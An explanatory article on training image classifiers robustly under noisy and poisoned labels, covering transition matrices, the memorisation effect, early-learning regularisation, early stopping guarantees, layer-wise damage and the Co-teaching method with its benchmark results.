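# Learning Robust Features from Noisy and Poisoned Training Data

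## What are learned features, and how can training data be corrupted?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might classify a photograph as "cat" or "truck", or an X-ray as "healthy" or "pneumonia". Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn from a training set of examples that people have already labelled with a class. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* that the share of wrong labels in real-world datasets ranges from 8.0% to 38.5%. Inputs can also contain mistakes, and sometimes people plant them on purpose. Researchers who work on robust features study how a network trained on such data can still learn a sound internal description of its inputs and a sound classifier on top of it.

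Research on labelling errors predates deep learning. *A Survey of Label-noise Representation Learning* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2020) begins its history in 1988, with a proof by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird that a learning algorithm can cope with random labelling errors as long as they affect fewer than half of the examples. Researchers in statistics later looked for training objectives that such errors would not bias. Around 2015, researchers turned to deep networks, which learn their own features from the input, and had to ask whether labelling errors damage those features too.

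Some of this work is called "trustworthy representation learning", a phrase that comes from researchers around Bo Han, a computer scientist at Hong Kong Baptist University. His TMLR Group's tutorial, *Trustworthy Machine Learning Under Imperfect Data*, equates it with label-noise representation learning, and Han's biography there gives two methods, Co-teaching and Masking, as examples. Later work uses "trustworthy" more broadly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning under Imperfect Data* (Han and Liu, 2025) is a book that also covers inputs from outside the training distribution, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2025) surveys topics from noisy data to privacy and data poisoning. "Trustworthy" is the label for a research programme whose technical claims are about robustness, which also has several meanings.

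### The feature extractor and the head

A deep network turns an input into a prediction through a series of layers. The layers before the last one form the feature extractor, which outputs a vector of numbers called the features, or representation, of that input. The last layer, usually linear, is called the head and turns the features into class predictions.

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018), for example, used a network that takes in a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers, three per pixel. Nine convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the picture, and an averaging step reduce these numbers to 128 features. The head then computes ten weighted sums of the features, one for each class, and softmax converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Because the head is linear, it can separate two classes only with a flat boundary in the 128-dimensional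 space, so any more complicated processing has to happen in the extractor.

Nobody specifies what the 128 features should measure. They come out of training, which works by reducing a loss, a number that grows with the mismatch between prediction and label. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. At each step the training program draws a small batch of examples B, averages their losses, and shifts all the network's parameters θ slightly in the direction that lowers the average:

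$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \, \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{(x,\tilde y) \in B} \ell\big(f(x;\theta), \tilde y\big)$$

Here f(x; θ) is the network's prediction for input x, ℓ is the loss, η is the step size, and ỹ is the recorded label. In the Co-teaching experiments, each batch held 128 images and training ran for 200 epochs, or full passes through the training set.

The correct label appears nowhere in this formula. If a picture of a cat carries the label "dog", the step makes "dog" a likelier answer for that picture. The adjustment also runs back through every layer, so it changes the extractor along with the head. (Deep networks tend to fit correct, easy examples before they fit wrong labels, a tendency known as the memorisation effect, and many of the remedies depend on it.)

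Damage to the extractor matters more than damage to the head because people reuse extractors. The head in the example has only 1,290 parameters, counting one constant per class. A developer with a new task and little data can keep the extractor and train a new head, but any flaw in the features carries over. Han and colleagues' 2025 survey describes a case of this in models such as CLIP, which learn from pairs of images and texts by mapping both into one feature space. Web-crawled collections contain pairs in which the text does not match the image, and this does the same harm as a wrong class label. Han and colleagues write that such mismatches can severely degrade performance on later tasks, such as searching for images by text.

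### Wrong labels and the transition matrix

Wrong labels have ordinary causes. Han and colleagues list crowd workers who lack the knowledge for a task, doctors who disagree with one another (and with their own earlier readings), and callers who have to name the fault on a bad internet phone line without knowing anything about networks. To reason about such errors, researchers describe them with a transition matrix T. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example whose correct class is i carries the label j:

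$$T_{ij} = P(\tilde y = j \mid y = i)$$

Each row of the matrix adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the probabilities that a label is right. The noise rate is the share of training examples with a wrong label. For datasets with clean labels, experimenters choose a matrix and draw noisy labels from it, so they know exactly the amount and type of noise they added.

Two ten-class matrices from the Co-teaching experiments serve as worked examples below. With 45% pair noise, 45% of the examples in each class are mislabelled as one other class, as when labellers confuse two similar breeds of dog. The first row of the matrix is 0.55, 0.45 and then eight zeros. Each later row shifts this pattern one cell to the right, and the tenth row wraps around, with 0.55 in the last cell and 0.45 in the first. With 50% symmetric noise, the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, so each diagonal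 cell holds 0.5 and every other cell holds 0.5/9, or about 0.056.

With 5,000 images in each class, as in the dataset CIFAR-10, the expected counts are these:

| Images of one class that | Pair noise, 45% | Symmetric noise, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| keep the correct label | 2,750 | 2,500 |
| get the label of the next class | 2,250 | about 278 |
| get the label of each of the other eight classes | 0 | about 278 |
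| Wrong labels among all 50,000 images | 22,500 | 25,000 |

Han and colleagues call pair noise much harder than symmetric noise, although symmetric noise produces more wrong labels here. Pair noise is harder because the correct label is only 10 percentage points more common than the one wrong label, whereas under symmetric noise it is about 44 points more common than each of nine wrong labels, as the table shows. Once pair noise passes 50%, the wrong label outnumbers the right one in every class, and no method can recover the correct classes without some further assumption. The corresponding threshold for symmetric noise over ten classes is 90%. Angluin and Laird's limit of one half applies to two classes, where pair and symmetric noise are the same.

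Stated noise rates are not always comparable between papers. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines uniform noise as replacing a label with one drawn at random from all the classes, including the correct one. With ten classes, a tenth of the redrawn labels are correct by chance, so a stated noise rate of 50% means that 45% of labels are wrong.

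Using a single matrix also assumes that every image of a class is equally likely to be mislabelled, but labellers make more mistakes on a blurred truck than on a sharp one. Models of instance-dependent noise let the probabilities vary with the input, so each x has its own matrix, with entries P(ỹ = j | y = i, x). These models are more realistic but far harder to estimate, since most inputs occur only once in the data, with one label. The theory for two classes keeps the problem manageable by limiting the noise. Under the Massart condition, for example, the probability of a flipped label may differ from input to input but must stay below a fixed limit, which is itself below one half. Song and colleagues found that most existing algorithms dealt only with noise that does not depend on the input.

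### Damaged inputs

The formal definition in Han and colleagues' 2020 survey assumes the inputs are intact. *Learning from Noisy Data with Robust Representation Learning* (Li, Xiong and Hoi, 2021) drops that assumption and describes two further problems as common in real data: corrupted inputs and out-of-distribution inputs, such as a photograph of a teapot in a collection of animals. None of the available labels is correct for the teapot, so the transition matrix has no row for it.

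Researchers have standard recipes for corrupting images. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) defines a corruption setting as a type of damage and a severity, using levels 1, 3 and 5 for mild, moderate and severe. The types include random sensor noise, spatter that hides part of the picture, fog, frost, snow, and shifts in brightness or contrast. According to Song and colleagues, researchers generally consider wrong labels more harmful than corrupted images. This is plausible, at least when the damage is mild, because a model can still learn about trucks from a foggy picture of a truck labeled "truck", but would learn something false from a sharp picture of a truck labeled "ship".

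### Noise and poisoning

Poisoning, unlike the errors discussed so far, is the deliberate corruption of training data. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) distinguishes it from noise for two-class problems, and the same distinction applies to ten classes. Under noise, corruption is part of the process that generates the data. As each example arrives, a chance mechanism, in the simplest case a biased coin, determines whether it can be tampered with, and the total is not fixed in advance. Under poisoning, an adversary chooses which examples to add or alter, up to a maximum number called the budget.

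Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning by who or what selects the examples to corrupt, largely regardless of malice. He counts malicious classification noise as noise because a coin flip selects the examples, even though an adversary then chooses their labels. He classes "nasty" noise as poisoning, despite its name, because the adversary looks over the whole training set and chooses which examples to replace. Others classify corruption differently. Some early theoretical work treated poisoning as an extreme case of noise, and Song and colleagues list deliberate label-flipping among the sources of noisy labels.

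The effect of wrong labels depends on which examples have them. Suppose that 500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10, or 1%, are wrong. If the errors are random, each of the ten classes has about 50 of them. Now suppose that 800 of the pictures show red trucks, and an adversary puts all 500 wrong labels on those pictures. Most red trucks are then mislabeled, and a classifier trained on the data may well fail on red trucks while its accuracy over all ten classes hardly changes.

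A poisoned example doesn't need a wrong label. In what Diochnos calls clean-label noise, the adversary alters the input but the label remains correct for the altered version, so checking the labels alone would not reveal the change. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. These corruptions happen before or during training, whereas adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker alters after training to fool the finished model.

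### Three meanings of "robust"

Most papers on noisy labels measure robustness by test accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions on separate, cleanly labeled examples after training on the corrupted set. Test accuracy is easy to compare, but it measures the extractor and head together, so a low score could come from bad features or from a bad head on good features.

A network can learn good features and still have very low accuracy. Suppose pair noise reaches 100%, so that every label is shifted to the next class. A network trained on this set learns to predict the next class every time, and its accuracy on clean test data is near zero. Its features are as good as those learned from clean labels because the task is the same apart from the class names, so a new head trained on clean labels would repair the network completely.

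Li and colleagues therefore measure the features directly. They freeze the trained network, fit a new linear model to the output of its second-to-last part using a small set of clean examples, and measure that model's error on test data. They call the result the predictive power of the representation. In one experiment, the task was to find the largest number of connections that any node in a graph has, and every training label included random noise that averaged 10 instead of 0. The network's test error was large, but the direction in which its features varied most had a clear linear relation to the true answers, so a new linear model could predict them from the features.

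Li and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simplified case. If the architecture suits the task, and the labelling errors depend on the input only through the features that determine the correct answer, the learned features keep their predictive power. Errors that depend only on the class, as in pair noise, meet the second condition because a network must recognise what is in a picture to predict which wrong label it will carry. The condition fails when errors follow some other visible pattern. For example, if labellers marked everything on a blue background as "ship", the extractor could lower its loss by detecting blue backgrounds. The measure also requires some clean labels, which many projects lack.

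Both measures are averages, so the red trucks would barely affect either, and neither is of much use for judging robustness to an adversary. Against poisoning, the stricter meaning of "robust" is a worst-case bound. The strongest form is a certificate, a proof that a particular prediction stays the same whichever training examples an attacker corrupts, up to a stated number. The proof covers even untried attacks, but it does not guarantee that the prediction is correct.

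### The datasets

Most of the experiments in this field use a handful of image collections. The sizes and noise rates below come from Song and colleagues.

| Dataset | Contents | Training images | Classes | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits in grey, 28 × 28 pixels | 60,000 | 10 | almost none |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | small colour photographs of objects and animals, 32 × 32 pixels | 50,000 each | 10 and 100 | almost none |
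| CIFAR-N (CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N) | the CIFAR images with labels from crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk | 50,000 each | 10 and 100 | about 9%, 18% or 40% (CIFAR-10N); about 26% or 40% (CIFAR-100N) |
| Clothing1M | pictures of clothes from shopping websites | 1 million | 14 | about 38.5% |
| WebVision | pictures from Flickr and Google image search | 2.4 million | 1,000 | about 20% |

MNIST and the original CIFAR sets have almost no wrong labels, so experimenters add errors using a matrix such as the two above. The errors in CIFAR-N, Clothing1M and WebVision arose during labelling or image collection, and the noise rates for these datasets are estimates.

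## What do wrong labels do to a network during training?

A deep network trained for long enough will learn the wrong labels along with the right ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. The images then gave no information about their labels, so a network could only memorise the labels one by one. A small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, reached 100% accuracy on the 50,000 random labels but scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. The same network trained on the correct labels scored 85.75% on test images, but its training accuracy was also 100%, so a perfect training score can't show whether the labels are right.

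Zhang and colleagues kept the same training settings for the random labels, and training took only a little longer. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network learned 95.2% of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n inputs made up of d numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 training set, that comes to 103,072 parameters, far fewer than the roughly 1.65 million in the small Inception network.

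The networks also fitted every label when only some of the labels had been redrawn at random. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, but a network trained on a partly corrupted set still did better than chance, so it had learned something true about the pictures as well as memorising the errors.

### Patterns first, errors later

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that these two kinds of learning happen in a particular order. They trained a simple network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With random inputs, the misclassification rate varied no more between examples than chance would predict. Real data contain patterns that many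 examples share, and a network learns the examples that fit those patterns within its first pass through the data.

Arpit and colleagues replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones. Accuracy on clean validation data peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as the network fitted the rest. They also measured the share of images so close to a decision boundary that an invisible change to the pixels would flip the prediction. This share rose sharply during the later phase, because the network had to bend its boundaries around single images to give them different labels from their neighbours.

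This order of learning is called the memorisation effect, and it makes test accuracy rise and then fall during training, sometimes to a very low level. In the Co-teaching experiments, Han and colleagues trained an unprotected network on MNIST with noisy labels. Its test accuracy, averaged over the last ten epochs, was 94% under 20% symmetric noise, 66.1% under 50% symmetric noise and 56.5% under 45% pair noise.

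### Why the correct labels win at first

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, showed that the same curve appears in a model simple enough to analyse completely. Their data form two clouds of points in p dimensions, one centred on a vector **v** and the other on −**v**. A linear classifier has to tell the clouds apart, and some of its labels are wrong. For each class c, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

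$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(\Theta)_c = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \,\big(p_{i,c} - \tilde y_{i,c}\big)$$

where p_{i,c} is the probability that the classifier gives to class c for example i, and ỹ_{i,c} is 1 if the recorded label is c and 0 otherwise. The bracket is a weight: it determines how hard each example pushes on the classifier.

Suppose that one cloud contains 100 pictures of cats, of which 75 are labeled "cat" and 25 "dog". At the start of training, the classifier gives every picture a probability of 0.5 for each class, so each picture has a weight of 0.5 in the update. Along the direction that all the cats share, the 75 correct labels push the cat score up and the 25 wrong ones push it down, so the score rises overall. The features specific to each picture point in different directions, and their effects largely cancel out.

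As the classifier learns the shared direction, each picture's weight in the gradient changes. Once the classifier gives the cats a probability of 0.75, each correctly labelled cat has a weight of only 0.25 and each mislabelled one has a weight of 0.75. The two groups' contributions along the shared direction then cancel, so the classifier stops learning along it. The remaining gradient points along the peculiarities of individual pictures, and the mislabelled pictures have the largest weights. If the space has enough dimensions, the classifier can use these peculiarities to fit every wrong label separately.

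Liu and colleagues prove a precise version of this. In their theorem, each label is redrawn at random with probability Δ, so about half of the redrawn labels are wrong. If the clouds are tight enough and the number of dimensions per example is between 1 − Δ/2 and 1, three things happen with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow. First, the gradient points largely towards the correct separator up to some step T, and by then the classifier's accuracy on the mislabelled examples has improved. Second, over the same period, the weights of the correctly labelled examples shrink and those of the mislabelled ones grow. Third, if training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorises every wrong label.

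A deep network has no fixed direction **v**, but its gradient contains the same weight, p − ỹ, multiplied by a term for how the network's outputs depend on its parameters. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) analysed the start of training in such a network. Random labels are unrelated to the examples' features, so over a large dataset the contributions of these examples average out to nearly zero. Correctly labelled examples of one class tend to activate the same features, so their contributions add up. This matched measurements on VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, where the part of the gradient that depends on the labels came mostly from the correctly labelled examples early in training.

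This averaging argument fits symmetric noise much better than pair noise. At the start of training, a ten-class network gives each class a probability of 0.1. Under 50% symmetric noise, the pictures of one class give an average push of +0.40 to the correct class and about −0.04 to every other class. Under 45% pair noise, the average push is +0.45 to the correct class and +0.35 to the neighbouring one, so the wrong labels don't cancel out and the network learns them as a pattern too.

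### Early-learning regularisation

Liu and colleagues drew a remedy from this analysis. The network's early predictions are often right even where the label is wrong, so the training program can remember them and hold the network to them later. For each example it keeps a target **t**, a running average of the network's past output probabilities **p**, and adds a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ELR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\big(1 - \langle p_i, t_i \rangle\big)$$

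Here ⟨p, t⟩ is the sum over classes of prediction times target, and λ sets the strength of the term. The term falls as the prediction and the target agree more confidently on one class. The table shows its effect on the weights in the example of the 100 cats, with λ = 2 for illustration and targets equal to the current predictions.

| Push on the cat score | At the start (probability 0.5) | Shared direction fitted (0.75) | Same point, with the extra term |
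|---|---|---|---|
| Each cat labelled "cat" | up 0.50 | up 0.25 | up 0.75 |
| Each cat labelled "dog" | down 0.50 | down 0.75 | down 0.25 |
| Average over all 100 | up 0.25 | 0 | up 0.50 |

With the extra term, the correctly labelled cat images keep influencing the weight updates, while the mislabelled ones lose most of their influence. The network therefore continues to learn the shared direction after the point where ordinary training would have started fitting the wrong labels.

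Early-learning regularisation raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.9% to 89.2% when 40% of labels were redrawn at random, and from 53.8% to 73.9% when 80% were. When 40% of labels were corrupted in a class-dependent way, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 90.1%. On CIFAR-100 with 80% of labels redrawn, it rose from 18.1% to 29.8%, hardly better than the 29.2% of a rival loss function that doesn't use past predictions.

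A fuller version, ELR+, adds a second network, an average of the network's weights over time, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images. With 80% of the labels redrawn, these additions together raised accuracy from 72.5% to 88.6%. On Clothing1M, whose label errors are real, ordinary training scored 69.1%, the basic method 72.9%, and ELR+ 74.8%.

The method depends on the early predictions being right. If most red trucks carry a wrong label, as in the adversary example above, the early predictions for red trucks will probably be wrong too, and the extra term would then reinforce the error.

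### Early stopping and its guarantee

A simpler response to the curve is to stop training near its peak. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves that this recovers every correct label under certain conditions.

The inputs are vectors of length 1 that form K clusters of roughly equal size. Every input lies within a small distance ε₀ of its cluster's centre. All inputs in a cluster belong to the same class, but a class may consist of several clusters. Each class has a number between −1 and 1 as its label, and the labels of any two classes differ by at least δ. At most a fraction ρ of the labels in each cluster are wrong, and these errors need not be random.

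The network has one hidden layer of k units with a smooth activation function. Its output weights stay fixed, and gradient descent on the squared error changes only the hidden weights, from a random start. If **C** is the matrix of cluster centres, and λ(**C**) measures how easily the network can tell the centres apart, the theorem requires, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$k \gtrsim \frac{K^2 \lVert C \rVert^4}{\lambda(C)^4}, \qquad \varepsilon_0 \lesssim \frac{\delta\,\lambda(C)^2}{K^2}, \qquad \rho \le \frac{\delta}{8}$$

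Then, with high probability, after a number of steps proportional to ‖C‖²/λ(C), the network predicts the correct class for every input within ε₀ of a cluster centre. This includes all the mislabelled training examples.

The proof splits the network's training error into the part it would have with correct labels and the part due to the wrong ones. Inputs in one cluster are nearly identical, so a small change to the weights moves all their outputs together, and gradient descent removes the first part of the error in a few steps. To fit a wrong label, the network must give very different outputs to two nearly identical inputs. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak also proved that this requires changing the weights by at least the order of δ/ε₀, which takes gradient descent many more steps.

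Ordinary training breaks nearly all of these assumptions.

| | In the theorem | In typical training on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | tight clusters, each within one class | varied photographs |
| Network | one hidden layer, smooth activation, fixed output weights | many layers, often with a non-smooth activation, all trained |
| Loss | squared error on a single number | cross-entropy over ten classes |
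| Each training step | uses the whole training set | uses a small batch |
| Wrong labels | at most δ/8 of each cluster | 45% or 50% in the worked examples |

The most striking gap between the theorem and practice is the limit on wrong labels. With two classes, the labels can be −1 and 1, so δ = 2 and the theorem tolerates 25% wrong labels. With ten classes, the labels have to fit in the same interval, so δ is at most 2/9 and the limit falls to 1/36, or about 2.8%. In practice, early stopping works with far more wrong labels. When Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak redrew half of the MNIST labels at random, an early-stopped network still gave the correct class for close to 100% of its training images. They also found some support for the assumption about clusters. For aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10, only 10 to 20 directions dominated how the network's outputs responded to changes in its roughly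 270,000 parameters. The theorem describes a mechanism that probably operates in real networks, but it guarantees nothing at the noise rates of the worked examples.

It also leaves open when to stop, since nobody knows the constants or λ(**C**) for a real dataset. Developers usually watch accuracy on a separate validation set, ideally with clean labels. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner, 2024) found that a validation set with the same noise as the training set often works almost as well. With ten classes and 50% symmetric noise, for example, a correct prediction matches the noisy label half of the time and a wrong one about 5.6% of the time, so on average accuracy on the noisy labels rises whenever true accuracy does.

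Under pair noise, accuracy on the noisy labels can rise while true accuracy falls. A correct prediction matches the noisy label 55% of the time, a prediction of the neighbouring class 45% of the time, and any other prediction never. If a network goes from 70% correct and 10% neighbouring-class predictions to 68% and 20%, its expected accuracy on the noisy labels rises from 43% to about 46%.

### Which layers take the damage?

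Early stopping ends training for all layers at the same time. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, suspected that the best time to stop differs between layers, since the error signal enters at the output and travels backwards. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels for various numbers of epochs. Each time, they froze the layers up to a chosen depth, reset the remaining ones and trained those on clean labels. They used the resulting accuracy to measure how useful the frozen layers still were. The later layers reached their best state after fewer epochs than the earlier ones and deteriorated more with further training.

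Their remedy, progressive early stopping, gives each part of the network its own stopping time. On CIFAR-10, they trained the whole network for 25 epochs, then froze everything except the last block and the head. They reset those two parts and trained them for 7 epochs, then froze the block and trained a new head for 5 epochs. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of test accuracy over five runs.

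| CIFAR-10 | Pair noise, 45% | Symmetric noise, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary early stopping | 60.6% ± 5.6 | 70.8% ± 1.2 |
| Progressive early stopping | 62.4% ± 2.3 | 75.9% ± 1.3 |

The five-point gain under symmetric noise is much larger than the spread between runs. Under pair noise, the gain is smaller than the spread, although the results vary less from run to run.

Stephenson and colleagues trained VGG-16 and other networks on CIFAR-100 with half of the labels shuffled, until the networks had memorised the labels. At each layer, they then measured how easily flat boundaries could separate the classes. They did this twice for the mislabelled images, once grouping them by the wrong labels used in training and once by the correct ones.

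At the epoch with the best test accuracy, the correct classes became easier to separate with each successive layer, even among mislabelled images. By the end of training, the early layers had hardly changed, but in the last few layers the mislabelled images had regrouped by their wrong labels and their correct classes had become harder to separate again. The change increased abruptly with depth. Gradients in the early layers remained sizeable until well after memorisation, so a lack of training signal does not explain why those layers changed so little.

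Stephenson and colleagues then tried to undo the damage by returning only the last convolutional layer of the fully trained VGG-16 to its parameters from an earlier epoch. They left the three linear layers after it, including the head, unchanged. The network recovered more than 90% of the accuracy of the best early-stopped model, so much of the harm in this network was at the end of the feature extractor, and the old head worked well once that layer was restored.

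Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (October 2025) reached a different answer in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*. They compared features without labels, using a measure called Information Imbalance. For each image, they found the nearest neighbour in one feature space and checked how near that neighbour was in another. A value close to 0 means neighbours in the first space are also neighbours in the second, and a value close to 1 means the two spaces are unrelated. The value can differ depending on which space comes first, which shows whether one space holds more information than the other.

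Umar and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images and networks with four convolutional stages on the whole of CIFAR-10, varying the networks' width and the share of redrawn labels. In networks too narrow to fit all their labels, some noise made the features slightly more informative. In networks just wide enough to fit them all, noise made the features less informative. As the networks grew wider still, the features learned from noisy labels became nearly equivalent to those learned from clean labels. The ten class scores, which the head computes one layer later, still varied between training runs, and varied more as noise increased. These results suggest that moderate noise in a very wide network mainly damages the head.

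Features learned from noisy and clean labels may be similar partly because neither set has moved far from the features of an untrained layer. A wide enough layer with random, untrained weights already provides features that suit many tasks, and Umar and colleagues found that the features learned from clean labels on MNIST became equivalent to such random features as networks and data grew. However, a new classifier trained on the correct labels did worse with features learned from completely random labels than with untrained random features, though the gap shrank in wider networks.

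In these studies, wrong labels leave the early layers usable but make the class scores worse. The results differ for the last layers of the extractor, possibly because the studies' designs differ. Stephenson and colleagues used deeper networks and 100 classes, and measured how well the correct classes separate. Umar and colleagues used simple networks and ten classes, and measured which images lie close together. That measure can stay much the same on average even when the boundary between two similar classes gets worse. Umar and colleagues list the simplicity of their networks and datasets as a limitation.

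The wider literature also disagrees about where in a network memorisation happens. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, places it in the last few layers, on the grounds that networks that generalise resemble one another more in those layers than networks that memorise do. The overview in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) finds no consensus. It cites studies that point to the last layers, one that found the responsible neurons scattered across the whole network, and another that found the classifier was not responsible.

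A developer with some clean labels can use the test of Bai and colleagues to determine whether the damage reached a particular network's extractor. It did if replacing the head alone does not restore the accuracy but replacing the final block and head together does.

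## How does Co-teaching work, and what did its experiments show?

Unlike early stopping, Co-teaching trains to the end but leaves out examples whose labels are probably wrong. It can use the loss to filter them out because of the memorisation effect. While a network has fitted mainly correct labels, examples with wrong labels tend to have larger losses. Han and colleagues train two networks together, and each selects the examples that the other trains on.

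### The algorithm

The two networks, f and g, have the same architecture but start from different random weights. In each epoch, the program shuffles the training set, cuts it into small batches and takes four steps for each batch:

1. It computes the loss of every example under f and keeps the fraction R(T) with the smallest losses. These examples form the set D_f.
2. It does the same with g to form the set D_g.
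3. It updates the weights of f with a gradient step on D_g, the examples that g picked.
4. It updates the weights of g with a gradient step on D_f.

In symbols, with step size η, the two updates are

$$w_f \leftarrow w_f - \eta\,\nabla \ell(f, D_g), \qquad w_g \leftarrow w_g - \eta\,\nabla \ell(g, D_f)$$

Suppose f gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". The loss is 0.36 if the recorded label is "cat" and 1.61 if it is "dog", so the picture is much more likely to be left out of D_f if its label is wrong. The filter also removes some correctly labeled examples, such as a blurred picture of a cat for which f gives "cat" a probability of only 0.15, resulting in a loss of 1.90. Both networks rank every example again in the next epoch, so no example is removed permanently.

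The fraction R(T) shrinks as training goes on:

$$R(T) = 1 - \tau \cdot \min\!\left(\frac{T}{T_k},\, 1\right)$$

Here T is the epoch number (not the transition matrix), τ is the final share of examples to drop, and T_k is the epoch at which the drop rate reaches τ. Han and colleagues set T_k to 10 and τ to the true noise rate. With 45% pair noise and a batch of 128, the drop rate at epoch 5 is 0.45 × 5/10 = 0.225, so each network keeps about 99 examples. From epoch 10 onwards, each keeps 55% of the batch, or about 70. With 50% symmetric noise, each keeps 96 at epoch 5 and 64 from epoch 10 onwards.

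The gradual start also relies on the memorisation effect. The program can safely keep nearly every example in the first few epochs, but it has to be dropping examples by the time the networks would begin to fit the wrong labels.

### Why exchange the examples?

A single network could use the same filter to select its own training examples. The self-paced version of MentorNet, the closest rival in the experiments, essentially does this. *MentorNet* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) trained one network to supervise another. The supervising network gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, based on its loss, its label and how far training has progressed. It must learn how to set these weights from examples with checked labels, which can come from a different dataset. A weighting scheme learned on a small part of CIFAR-10 also worked on CIFAR-100.

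Without any checked labels, MentorNet falls back on a fixed rule such as self-paced learning, which chooses the weights v to minimise

$$\sum_i v_i\,(\ell_i - \lambda), \qquad 0 \le v_i \le 1$$

A term lowers the sum only if the example's loss ℓ is below the threshold λ, so the best weight is 1 for examples with a loss below λ and 0 for those above it. This self-paced version is the only version of MentorNet that Han and colleagues compared with Co-teaching, so their results don't show how Co-teaching would perform against a MentorNet that had learned from checked labels.

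Han and colleagues object to using a single network because its mistakes reinforce themselves. Suppose the network wrongly gives a low loss to a picture of a cat labelled "dog". It then trains on that picture, which lowers the loss further and makes the picture more likely to pass the filter next time. In Co-teaching, a mistake by f changes the weights of g instead. Since g started from different weights, it may still give the picture a high loss, and as long as g filters out the picture, f doesn't train on it. Han and colleagues compare this to students checking each other's exam papers because they overlook their own errors.

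This argument is intuitive, and Han and colleagues left a theoretical analysis to future work. The exchange also doesn't fully prevent the networks from reinforcing their own mistakes. If f keeps picking the mislabelled cat, g trains on it in every epoch and may eventually fit the wrong label. Then g picks the picture too, and f trains on it. How long this takes depends on how different the two networks remain. Co-teaching was inspired by Co-training, an older method for partly labelled data in which two classifiers use separate sets of features. The Co-teaching networks instead see the same pictures and initially differ only in their random weights.

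Decoupling also trains two networks but chooses examples differently. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2017), in *Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"*, observed that late in training, a good classifier disagrees mostly with wrong labels, so those labels cause most of its updates. They therefore update both networks only on examples for which the networks predict different classes. This rule doesn't use the label, so the share of wrong labels among the updates stays roughly constant instead of rising.

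Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved a result for the perceptron, a simple linear classifier, on two classes that a flat boundary can separate. If each label flips with probability μ, the expected number of updates is at most

$$\frac{3(4K+1)}{(1-2\mu)^2}\,\lVert w^* \rVert^2$$

where w* is a correct separator and K is the length of the longer starting vector. Noise raises this bound by a factor of 4 at μ = 0.25 and of 100 at μ = 0.45. The bound means that the updates come to an end, but the classifier may still be poor when they do. Two identical perceptrons never disagree and so never learn. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also constructed correctly labelled data on which random starting weights very probably leave an error of at least 1/8. They recommend some ordinary training first.

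### Results at high and low noise

Han and colleagues tested the methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 45% pair noise, 50% symmetric noise and 20% symmetric noise. They used the same nine-layer network for every method and ran each experiment five times. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the last ten epochs. Forward correction adjusts the loss with an estimated transition matrix.

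| | Standard training | Forward correction | Decoupling | MentorNet (self-paced) | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pair 45% | 56.52 | 0.24 | 58.03 | 80.88 | **87.63** |
| MNIST, symmetric 50% | 66.05 | 79.61 | 81.15 | 90.05 | **91.32** |
| MNIST, symmetric 20% | 94.05 | **98.80** | 95.70 | 96.70 | 97.25 |
| CIFAR-10, pair 45% | 49.50 | 6.61 | 48.80 | 58.14 | **72.62** |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 48.87 | 59.83 | 51.49 | 71.10 | **74.02** |
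| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 76.25 | **84.55** | 80.44 | 80.76 | 82.32 |
| CIFAR-100, pair 45% | 31.99 | 1.60 | 26.05 | 31.60 | **34.81** |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 25.21 | 41.04 | 25.80 | 39.00 | **41.37** |
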